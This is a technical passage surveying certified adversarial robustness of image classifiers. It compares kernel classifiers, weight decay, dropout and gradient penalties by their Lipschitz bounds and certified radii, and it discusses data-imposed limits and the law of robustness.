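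The Gaussian kernel classifier was more accurate than both networks on all three data sets under 100-step gradient attacks with perturbations of L2 norm 1 to 6. A second classifier with a five-layer inverse kernel, built by repeatedly applying 1/(2 − ⟨x, y⟩), did only about as well as the ReLU network. The Gaussian classifier's gradients were still useful to the attacker, since perturbations of norm up to 8 could turn each of ten random MNIST images into any chosen digit, and the results looked like those digits to a person.

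It is less clear that the slope limit caused the robustness, because the comparison has no Gaussian kernel classifier without the limit. At σ = 2, a single Gaussian bump would need a height of about 330 to reach the slope limit of 100, so the limit may hardly have restricted training. A limit this high also certifies little. If the score vector has a Lipschitz constant of 100, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.007, almost a thousand times smaller than the largest attacks in the experiment. Cranko and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified radii.

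### Kernel classifiers against networks under attack

Kernel classifiers trained without any slope limit were considerably robust in later experiments. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared them with fully connected and convolutional networks on several image data sets. Most of their attacks limit the change to each pixel rather than the L2 norm of the whole change. On a 784-pixel image, a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows an L2 norm of up to 0.88, and a limit of 20/255 allows up to 2.2.

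The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under a gradient attack. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet a much larger one.

| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| Laplacian kernel, squared loss | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| Laplacian kernel, cross-entropy | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% |

The kernel classifiers lose accuracy much more slowly as the attack grows, but they are slightly less accurate on clean images. The difference under attack can be even larger in two-class problems. For one pair of clothing types at an attack size of 20/255, a Gaussian kernel classifier was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network.

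On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained with cross-entropy kept 73.4% accuracy under perturbations of size 40/255. Adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% (LeNet) and 20.1% (fully connected), although their training had covered perturbations only up to 16/255. The kernel alone can't explain this result, because Gaussian kernel classifiers trained with the squared loss and the hinge loss kept only 12.5% and 16.2%. The training loss and the settings chosen with it evidently have a large effect.

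The advantage shrinks on harder images. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks on four of them, by up to 4 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one Gaussian kernel classifier reached only 62.6% accuracy without an attack. Learning from the data how to weight the input directions raised this to 82.5%, but lowered accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

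### Penalising gradients with kernel derivatives

Yadav and colleagues also propose a training method for kernel classifiers that approximates adversarial training. For a small perturbation, the worst possible loss is roughly the current loss plus ε times the norm of the loss gradient. With two classes and the logistic loss, whose slope is at most 1, they minimise

Σ_i [ℓ_i(f(x_i)) + ε ‖∇f(x_i)‖] + (λ/2) ‖f‖²,

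where the last term is the squared RKHS norm. The gradient norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, as in the proof of the certificate. In the L2 case, the middle term is close to the Cross-Lipschitz penalty but without the square. The objective is convex in f.

The best f is no longer a weighted sum of the functions k(x, x_i) alone. It has the form

f(x) = Σ_i [α_i k(x, x_i) + ⟨β_i, ∇k(x, x_i)⟩],

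with one number α_i and one vector β_i for each training point. The reason is that in an RKHS, evaluating a derivative of f at x_i is also an inner product, this time with a derivative of the kernel. Any part of f perpendicular to all the kernels and kernel derivatives at the training points would increase the norm without changing the loss or the gradients there.

For the Gaussian kernel, the derivative term is zero at x_i but has a nonzero slope there, so it can flatten the score at that training point without changing the score's value. Hein and Andriushchenko's classifier has no such terms, so its optimum is the best among weighted sums of kernels, but the RKHS may contain a better function.

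The extra terms require much more computation. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a two-class problem has 47 million coefficients instead of 60,000. For ten classes, the full form would need 471 million. Yadav and colleagues reduce this to about 48 million by letting all classes share one direction β_i at each training point, scaled differently for each class. However, the set of functions with this structure isn't convex, so training is no longer guaranteed to find a global optimum. Training on ten classes took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for an ordinary kernel classifier.

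The method improved robustness under attack. Yadav and colleagues repeated an attack at different sizes to estimate the distance to the decision boundary for 388 to 479 test images from each of three data sets. The gradient-penalised classifier had the largest distances of all the models, but on Fashion-MNIST it also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

### Kernel settings and misleading gradients

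Yadav and colleagues found that a smaller kernel width made classifiers more robust to their attacks. The ridge penalty, their name for the RKHS-norm penalty, made little difference until it was large, at which point it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Among the Matérn kernels, the rougher ones did better.

The opposite choices give better certificates. In the two-point example, narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.1 cut the certified radius from 0.66 to 0.07, and the roughest Matérn kernels have no Lipschitz certificate at all. Part of the conflict may come from the attacks. As the kernel narrows in that example, the decision boundary stays where it is, but the slope at the training points drops to practically zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

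To look for such failures, Yadav and colleagues added SPSA, an attack that estimates the model's gradients from how the loss changes under small random perturbations instead of computing them directly. For most models SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack, which suggests that the computed gradients were not misleading. But SPSA changed each pixel by at most 0.001 when estimating gradients, so it would also struggle where the scores are flat over longer distances. They took their gradient attacks from AutoAttack and similar methods but left out AutoAttack's random search, which might have shown whether flat regions were a problem.

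SPSA did expose one failure, in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random cosine waves. Some of these waves have very high frequencies, and such a wave can dominate the gradient even if it hardly affects the score. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises steadily apart from a ripple of height 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A gradient attack on such a function often steps in the wrong direction. SPSA lowered the accuracy of these classifiers well below the gradient attack's figure, so the gradient attack had overstated their robustness. Gaussian random features, which rarely include such high frequencies, did not show this problem.

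Yadav and colleagues obtain all their distances from attacks and give no certificates. A certificate for their Gaussian classifiers, including those with derivative terms, would need only the margin, the kernel width and the RKHS norm of the score difference, which can be computed from the trained coefficients.

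## How the certificates compare with those from weight decay and dropout

Weight decay and dropout both act on the weights that determine the score gradients, though neither penalises those gradients directly. Either method could therefore enlarge the certified radii as a side effect. For a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate how much each controls the Lipschitz constant.

### Weight decay limits the path norm

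Let g(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(⟨u_r, x⟩) again be the difference between two scores. For each hidden unit, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

½(a_r² + ‖u_r‖₂²) ≥ |a_r| ‖u_r‖₂,

since the left side minus the right side is ½(|a_r| − ‖u_r‖₂)². Adding up all the units gives

½ Σ_r (a_r² + ‖u_r‖₂²) ≥ Σ_r |a_r| ‖u_r‖₂ ≥ L.

The middle term is the path norm, so half the sum of squared weights is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Among the equivalent rescalings of a ReLU network described earlier, this bound is smallest when |a_r| = ‖u_r‖₂ for every unit r, and it then equals the path norm. Weight decay is therefore a penalty on the path norm at a minimum of the training objective. With several classes, the same argument holds for the whole score vector if we replace |a_r| with the norm of all the output weights of unit r.

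Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would leave the certified radii unchanged, but weak weight decay does more than that. Take two classes, and let γ be the smallest margin on the training set divided by the path norm P. The cross-entropy is then roughly e^(−γP), and training minimises

e^(−γP) + λP.

The best P for a given γ is (1/γ) log(γ/λ), which makes the objective (λ/γ)(1 + log(γ/λ)). When λ is very small, the network with the largest γ has the lowest objective. Dividing a margin by the path norm gives a valid certified radius, so the optimal solution under weak weight decay maximises the smallest such radius on the training set. But gradient descent may not find that solution, and the path norm can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant.

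### Dropout limits the outputs of the hidden units

Suppose dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability q and divides the outputs of the units it keeps by q, so that the average output stays the same. The network then computes

Σ_r a_r (b_r/q) σ(⟨u_r, x⟩),

where each b_r is independently 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The mean of this random output is g(x). The factor b_r/q has variance 1/q − 1 = (1 − q)/q, and the variances of independent units add up.

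For squared loss, the expected loss is the loss of the mean output plus the variance. Averaged over the training points, dropout therefore minimises

mean (y − g(x))² + ((1 − q)/q) Σ_r a_r² · mean σ(⟨u_r, x⟩)².

The second term is the dropout penalty. It contains the hidden units' outputs at the training points, but no derivative with respect to the input.

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, derive the same penalty and identify a case in which it does control the weights. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero and have the same unit variance in every direction, the mean of σ(⟨u_r, x⟩)² for a ReLU is ½‖u_r‖₂². The sum in the penalty is then ½ Σ_r a_r² ‖u_r‖₂². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm of a network with m units is at most

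√m · √(Σ_r a_r² ‖u_r‖₂²),

so a small dropout penalty implies a limit on the Lipschitz constant. The factor √m makes this limit loose for wide networks. With 1,024 units it is 32.

Images don't have such a distribution, and without it the limit doesn't hold. Arora and colleagues prove that for any number C, there is a distribution of inputs of length 1 and a single-unit network whose dropout penalty is at most 1 but whose weight vector is longer than C. For example, if an input value always stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in the training data, a unit can multiply it by 100 and still have an output of at most 1. If an attacker then moves that value outside its usual range, the output can change 100 times as much as the value does.

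In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image, so their input weights have no effect on the training outputs. With dropout alone, these weights keep their random initial values. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero, and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty reduces their effect on the scores because it applies to the gradient with respect to every pixel.

For cross-entropy, the dropout formula is only approximate. With two classes, expanding the loss to second order gives the penalty

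½ ((1 − q)/q) Σ_r a_r² · mean [p(1 − p) σ(⟨u_r, x⟩)²],

where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the decision boundary but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Images that the network already classifies confidently therefore contribute little, whereas the Cross-Lipschitz penalty gives every training image the same weight.

### Two networks with the same penalties

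Neither penalty accounts for whether the units depend on the same input coordinate, as two small networks illustrate. Each has 100 ReLU units with output weights of 1/10 and input weight vectors of Euclidean norm 1, and the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Each unit depends on a different coordinate in network A, while all the units depend on the same one in network B.

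| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 101 | 101 |
| Path norm | 10 | 10 |
| Dropout penalty for q = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spectral norm of the input weights | 1 | 10 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10 |
| Mean squared gradient norm | 0.5 | 50 |

When all the units of network A are on, its gradient has 100 perpendicular parts of length 0.1, which add up to length 1. In network B, the parts all point the same way and add up to length 10. Weight decay and dropout depend on the size of each unit's contribution but not on the angles between them. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty depends on both because it squares the norm of the sum.

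Network B isn't necessarily easier to fool. Its output has a standard deviation of 5.8, compared with 0.58 for network A, so its margins may be ten times as large too. Dividing network B's output weights by ten makes the comparison fairer. Both networks then have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a mean squared gradient norm of 0.5, so they have the same Cross-Lipschitz penalty. But the path norm is 10 for network A and 1 for network B, and the dropout penalties are 0.5 and 0.005. At equal steepness, weight decay and dropout therefore both favour network B, whose units all respond to the same direction.

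The dropout penalty also depends on how many units the output weight is split across. The function 10 ReLU(x₁) has a Lipschitz constant of 10 however we build it. Its dropout penalty is 50 with a single unit of output weight 10, 0.5 with that weight split equally among 100 identical units, and 0.05 with 1,000. The path norm is 10 in all three cases. Duplicating units in a wide network can therefore reduce the dropout penalty without reducing the Lipschitz constant.

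Experiments suggest that training does something similar. According to *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), the weights of many units in a ReLU network line up in a few directions, or "condense", when the network is trained with dropout, but not without it. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) shows that dropout tends to equalise the weight norms of the hidden units in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function.

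Arora and colleagues measured how evenly the units contribute in one-hidden-layer networks that distinguish the MNIST digits 4 and 7. Their measure is 1 if all units contribute equally and 1/√m if only one unit contributes. Higher dropout rates made the contributions more equal, but the effect weakened as the networks grew wider. Networks A and B both score 1, so this measure does not indicate the Lipschitz constant.

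Practitioners often combine dropout with a limit on the norm of each unit's input weights, a habit that *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* (2020) traces to the original dropout work of 2014. If the limit is c, the path norm is at most c Σ_r |a_r|, so the combination controls the Lipschitz constant as long as the output weights a_r stay small. The combination still doesn't distinguish the two example networks, which both satisfy the limit c = 1.

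### The 2017 comparison

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the three methods on networks with 1,024 softplus units, using stochastic gradient descent in batches of 64 images. For each method they tried two learning rates and four strengths.

| Data | Learning rates | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty | Dropout probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
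| CIFAR-10 | 0.04, 0.1 | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.04, 0.1 | 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |

They trained in three settings. The plain setting used the original images. The augmented setting rotated each image by up to 9 degrees and cropped it at random, and on CIFAR-10 it also mirrored some images and varied their brightness and contrast. The third setting replaced half of every batch with adversarial images from a version of their attack that limits how much each pixel can change. The evaluation, however, used the L2 norm.

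On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger average certified radii and larger attack distances than weight decay and dropout, with similar or lower test error. Adversarial training improved both robustness measures further. Data augmentation did not make the networks more robust, which surprised Hein and Andriushchenko.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the Cross-Lipschitz networks did well on test error and attack distance, but their certified radii were not significantly better than those of the other networks. Augmentation lowered the test error but barely changed robustness. Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy and both robustness measures.

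The third data set, German traffic signs, has 43 classes, 34,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The published results cover only the plain setting. Dropout networks were clearly the most accurate. Their attack distances were about as large as those of the Cross-Lipschitz networks, which were larger than those of the weight decay networks. The certified radii differed little, but weight decay and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty gave slightly larger ones than dropout.

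Hein and Andriushchenko also tested the penalty on 32-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10. Attack distances were two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but test error was slightly higher and training took ten times as long. They had no certificate for networks of this depth, so part of the gain may have come from the attack working less well on flatter scores.

### Weighing the 2017 evidence

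Two hand-picked MNIST images make the difference look large. On the image described at the beginning, the attack distances were 1.2 for weight decay, 1.1 for dropout and 2.6 for the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. On the other, they were 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7. The first image was a favourable example because the altered digit looked ambiguous. On the further images they show, Hein and Andriushchenko describe the new decisions of all the networks, including the Cross-Lipschitz network, as clearly wrong.

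The main results appear only as plots of averages over the test set, so they don't show how many images each method certifies at a given distance. The comparison also depends on which bound is used. On MNIST, the radius from the product bound was 68% of the local radius for weight decay but only 21% for the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The Cross-Lipschitz network would therefore keep its lead under the product bound only if its local radii were more than about three times those of the weight-decay network. In the kernel experiments, the ordinary norm penalty had the larger certified radii but the Cross-Lipschitz penalty had the larger attack distances, so the ranking can also change with the measure used.

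The comparison also depends on the regularization strengths tested. Hein and Andriushchenko chose ranges in which every method would predict well. This is fair for comparing robustness at similar accuracy, but it excludes stronger weight decay, which might give larger certified radii with somewhat lower accuracy.

One reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper praised the theorem and leaned towards acceptance, but found the experiments weak because they used very simple models and "toy-ish" data sets. The reviewer also noted that penalising derivatives was already a well-known way to regularise networks. The experiments didn't include an older gradient penalty as a fourth method, so the MNIST result supports penalising gradients in general but doesn't show that penalising differences between score gradients is better than penalising the gradient of the loss, for example.

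### Stronger weight decay and larger certificates

Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, later tried a wider range of weight decay, training MNIST networks with four coefficients. The results without weight decay match those for their network with four weight layers and 128 units per hidden layer, so the other networks in the comparison presumably use the same architecture. They computed certified accuracy at ε = 1 with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer.

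| Weight decay | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased certified accuracy by 8 percentage points and hardly affected standard accuracy. Raising it again to 0.01 increased certified accuracy by almost 17 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 2. These results suggest that comparisons using only weak weight decay underestimate the certified accuracy it can achieve.

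The trend is more reliable than the absolute values. Abuduweili and Liu do not state how they scaled the pixels, and ε = 1 is a much smaller change if the pixel values run from 0 to 255. Their certified accuracies would be surprisingly high if the values run from 0 to 1. In the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, a similar method certified only 1.5% of images at ε = 1, even though the network was trained to have a small product bound.

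Removing layers had about as much effect on certified accuracy as strong weight decay. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached 94.2% accuracy and 86.4% certified accuracy without any weight decay. Its estimated Lipschitz constant was 76.0, almost twice that of the deeper network with the strongest weight decay, yet it had slightly more certified images. Differences in the margins may explain part of this, as may the interval bounds, which usually loosen with every layer.

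A second experiment separates the margin from the Lipschitz constant. *Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (Høier and Zach, 2020) studies networks whose hidden units take the values that minimise an energy function. This design guarantees that the hidden layers never amplify a change in the input, so the spectral norm of the last weight matrix bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Høier and Zach applied weight decay only to that matrix and compared coefficients of 0.00005 and 0.0005. In each cell of the table, the first value is for the weaker setting and the second is for the stronger one.

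| Data set | Lipschitz bound | Median margin | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 1.08 | 97.2% → 95.5% |
| KMNIST | 0.95 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 85.6% → 80.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.07 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 85.7% → 82.4% |

On MNIST, stronger weight decay halved the Lipschitz bound but reduced the median margin by only a quarter, so the median radius grew by 55%. On KMNIST, the bound fell by 56% and the margin by 40%, so the radius grew by 37%. If the margins had not shrunk, the radius would have at least doubled on both datasets.

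The training target probably helped preserve the margins. These networks are trained to output fixed target values, so shrinking all the scores increases the training error. Because weight decay acted on only one layer and the architecture already controlled the others, the gains may not carry over to an ordinary network.

### Lipschitz estimates without certificates

For dropout, the available measurements are of the Lipschitz constant, not certified radii. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, varying dropout and weight decay separately. They recorded the largest gradient norm over the training points, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound decreased as either dropout or weight decay increased.

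Khromov and Singh's gradient norms are consistent with the idea that weight decay and dropout make networks smoother, but they don't establish that the certified radii grew. Stronger regularisation usually reduces the margins too, and Khromov and Singh did not report margins.

They also added the largest gradient norm at the training points to the loss of a network with 256 hidden units, trained on MNIST1D, a small synthetic set of one-dimensional digit patterns. The test loss improved, but the product bound hardly changed. This fits the 2017 result that the product bound was especially loose for the Cross-Lipschitz network on MNIST, so a comparison based on that bound may miss the benefit of penalising slopes at the training points.

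The optimiser also has a large effect. During ordinary training of a 256-unit network on MNIST1D, both the product bound and the largest gradient norm grew more than sixtyfold. Both ended up much higher with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with stochastic gradient descent. The 2017 experiments used stochastic gradient descent, so their results for weight decay and dropout may not hold for the same networks trained with Adam.

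### Weight decay as a strict limit

Whether weight decay guarantees anything before training begins also depends on the optimiser. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use Muon, an optimiser whose weight updates have a known spectral norm. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − ηλ and then adds a matrix of spectral norm at most η. If the norm N of the weight matrix is at most 1/λ before the step, it is still at most

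N(1 − ηλ) + η ≤ 1/λ

afterwards. For a one-hidden-layer network, both weight matrices then have norm at most 1/λ, so the product bound is at most 1/λ². With λ = 0.1 it is at most 100. The common optimiser AdamW offers no such guarantee, because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit.

Even with Muon, weight decay shrinks all singular values of a matrix by the same proportion, although only the largest one determines the spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues therefore also tested a "spectral soft cap", which shrinks large singular values much more than small ones. In the example with 100 units, the input matrix of network A has 100 singular values equal to 1, while that of network B has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 10. The squares sum to 100 in both cases, so the weight-decay penalty is the same. An exact cap at 1 would leave network A unchanged and make network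 B a tenth as steep.

Newhouse and colleagues compared two networks that both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. They measure vectors by the root mean square of their entries, so for 3,072 input values and ten output scores, these bounds correspond to L2 constants of about 0.87 and 435.

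The 500-fold difference in the bound doesn't imply an equal difference in robustness. Under L2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the capped network lost accuracy more slowly, but it was also less confident on unaltered images, so part of the reduction in the bound came with smaller margins. Newhouse and colleagues did not compute certified radii for either network. The optimisers also differed, so the cap may not account for the whole effect.

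Another of their experiments used Muon to train all the networks, which had three layers and a hidden width of 256, on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with the soft cap, a stricter version of it or spectral normalisation (dividing each matrix by its spectral norm) all came within one percentage point of the accuracy of those trained with weight decay, and all had lower Lipschitz bounds. Limiting the spectral norm directly therefore keeps its advantage over weight decay when the optimiser is the same, at least as measured by the product bound.

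## When the guarantee is too small to mean anything

A certificate can be true and still rule out nothing that matters. For MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a useful yardstick is a change of one grey level in every pixel, which nobody would notice. Its L2 norm is

√784 × (1/255) = 28/255 ≈ 0.11.

The smallest possible change to an image stored with 256 grey levels is one level in a single pixel, which has norm 0.004. A certified radius below that covers no stored image except the original. Cranko and colleagues' slope limit gives a radius of 0.007 at a margin of 1, which covers a change of one grey level in three pixels. The 2017 kernel classifiers had mean certified radii of 0.037 to 0.058, at most about half the yardstick.

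Changing every input value by one grey level produces a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm grows with the number of values. The norm is 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Papers on deep Lipschitz networks often report certified accuracy at ε = 0.14, which is smaller than both. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) discusses the concern that a fixed radius means less for larger images, and responds that the radii can grow too because larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. For example, copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles the norm of every difference between two images.

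A certified radius below the yardstick can still be useful, because it covers every change up to that size, including the worst one. The margin of the ordinary 56-layer CIFAR-10 network described earlier fell to zero within a distance of 0.07, so a certified radius of 0.14 would rule out a failure that actually happens. Attacks on the shallow MNIST networks mostly needed distances above 1, so a radius of 0.05 rules out only changes that no known attack can exploit.

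### A loose bound

If the attack distance is many times the certified radius, the Lipschitz bound is the first thing to check. The attack distance was 33 to 69 times the certified radius for the 2017 kernel classifiers, and multiplying layer norms can cause a similar gap in networks.

A search for the steepest gradient shows how much a better global constant could help. Suppose the bound is 12 and the search finds a slope of 10. The true constant is between 10 and 12, so a better global constant can raise the radius by at most 20%. If the search finds nothing steeper than 0.5, a semidefinite bound may be worth computing. A local bound or a convex relaxation can help in either case. These remedies take computing time but don't affect accuracy, because they leave the classifier unchanged.

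The gradient at the image itself is not enough for this check. One reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper reported finding adversarial examples even where the gradient norm was small. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the margin may also be small, or the scores may become steeper a short distance away.

### A narrow kernel

A Gaussian kernel classifier can have a tiny certified radius even when its decision boundary is far away and its Lipschitz constant is known exactly. Take two training points p and q at distance 10 and let g(x) = k(p, x) − k(q, x). The boundary is halfway between them, at distance 5 from each, for any kernel width σ. The table gives the certified radius at p from the exact global Lipschitz constant and the best radius obtainable from the RKHS norm.

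| σ | Margin at p | Steepest slope | Radius from the exact constant | Radius from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 6.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0040 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a narrow kernel, the score falls from 1 to almost 0 close to p and then stays almost flat up to the boundary. A local constant doesn't help at σ = 0.1, because the steepest part of the bump is only 0.1 from its centre.

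The small certificate partly reflects real fragility. At distance 1 from p, the score is about 2 × 10⁻²², so a training point added there with a coefficient of −0.001 would reverse the decision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the kernel values round to zero beyond a distance of about 1.4, so the computed classifier has no decision over most of the gap. The true distance of 5 holds only in exact arithmetic and only if no other training point interferes.

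This seems to conflict with the finding by Yadav and colleagues that shorter length scales resisted attacks better. However, their appendix shows that the trend was clear for the Laplacian kernel but less regular for the Gaussian kernel, where it depended on the data set. The effect of length scale can also depend on the attack. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) studied Gaussian process classifiers, which are kernel classifiers that also estimate their own uncertainty. Highly optimised attacks tended to fool the classifiers with short length scales, while simpler attacks worked better against those with long ones.

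*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) avoids this dependence by computing a bound on how many input values an attacker must change to cause a confident change in classification. More regularisation usually made the classifiers more robust by this measure. The exception was a data set of banknotes, where very short length scales also gave robustness. Such short length scales give scores near zero away from the training data, which may make confident mistakes harder to produce without making the decisions stable.

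The remedy is a wider kernel, though a very wide one separates interleaved classes poorly. Since the norm penalty favours narrow kernels, choosing the width by certified accuracy on held-out images works better.

### Classes that lie close together

Some limits come from the data and apply to every classifier. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance D apart, and a classifier labels both correctly with certified radii r and r′. If r + r′ were greater than D, the certified balls around the images would overlap, and the classifier would have to assign both labels to the same point. Therefore r + r′ ≤ D, and at least one radius is no larger than D/2.

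A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this limit for the closest pair of training images from different classes. Each training image's distance to the decision boundary is at least half its distance to the nearest training image of another class. Computing these half-distances is a quick way to check whether the data could allow a larger radius.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the separation by the largest difference in any one pixel. Any two MNIST training images of different digits differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel. Their L2 distance is at least as large, so a radius of about 0.37 is possible for every training image, more than three times the yardstick. The actual L2 limit is probably much higher, because two digits usually differ in many pixels. In SVHN, one image appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can get both copies right. Removing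 three of the 73,257 training images raised the smallest separation to 0.094.

A few close pairs hardly affect certified accuracy, so it matters how many there are. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) turns the pairs into a lower limit on the error of any classifier under attack:

1. Take 2,000 images of a 3 and 2,000 of a 7, and link each 3 to every 7 within a distance of 2ε.
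2. An attacker with budget ε can move both images of a linked pair to their midpoint. Any classifier must then fail on at least one of them.
3. Choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice. If there are 400 such pairs, every classifier fails on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, or 10%.

For two classes, a standard theorem about matchings shows that this number is achievable, so the limit is exact for the chosen images. The limit doesn't depend on the type of classifier or how it is trained.

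The same paper found that adversarially trained networks had an error under attack above this limit, and that their training stopped converging beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the ε at which even the best possible classifier does no better than random guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two sets. The small radii on CIFAR-10 therefore don't come from images of different classes lying too close together.

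With ten classes, one perturbed image could come from three or more originals with different labels, and a classifier can be right about only one of them. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) found that accounting for these groups of three or more hardly changed the limit. It also compared the best certified models of the time with the lowest error possible on the full training sets. On MNIST, the models had an error of 27% at ε = 1.52 and 44% at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, their error was 60% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 2. The upper bound on the lowest possible error began to rise sharply only at about ε = 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the data left much room for improvement. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such limits beyond the error rate to losses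 such as cross-entropy.

These calculations cover a finite set of images, but new images may fall into the gaps between classes. For example, if two classes follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart, the lowest possible error is 0.13% without an attack. It rises to 2.3% at ε = 1, 16% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 3.

No training method can overcome a limit of this kind. One can correct wrong labels, remove contradictory duplicates, or use inputs that separate the classes better, such as more detailed images. Otherwise, the only choice is a smaller ε.

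### Noisy labels and too few hidden units

A network may also be too small to fit its training labels smoothly. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, stated this as a precise conjecture. Draw n inputs at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions and label each one 1 or −1 by a coin toss. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every one-hidden-layer network with m units that reproduces all n labels has

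Lipschitz constant ≥ c √(n/m)

for some fixed c > 0, whatever the size of its weights.

Random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two are more than 1 apart and some function with Lipschitz constant 2 fits all the labels. Such a function is hard to represent with few units. About n/d units are enough to memorise the labels, but the conjecture implies that a network this small has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the constant bounded as n grows takes about n units, one for each training point.

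Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general version for models whose parameters have limited size. Their argument rests on a property of high-dimensional spheres: a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average almost everywhere. It can't be near 1 on a large part of the sphere and near −1 on another large part unless L is large. The chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). Among N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

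N e^(−nd/L²),

which is tiny if L is well below √(nd / log N). For a model with p parameters of limited size, a finite set with log N ≈ p, up to logarithmic factors, approximates all the possible functions. A network with m hidden units has about md parameters, and √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m).

This counting argument fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because no finite set then approximates all the networks. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a network with a second hidden layer and unlimited weights can violate the law of robustness.

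In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture for one hidden layer and any piecewise-linear activation, including the ReLU, up to one logarithmic factor. For d ≥ 3 the bound is

Lipschitz constant ≥ c √(n / (m log(Cmnd))),

and it holds even if the network fits the labels only roughly, with a mean squared error of up to ½. For ReLU networks, the proof runs as follows:

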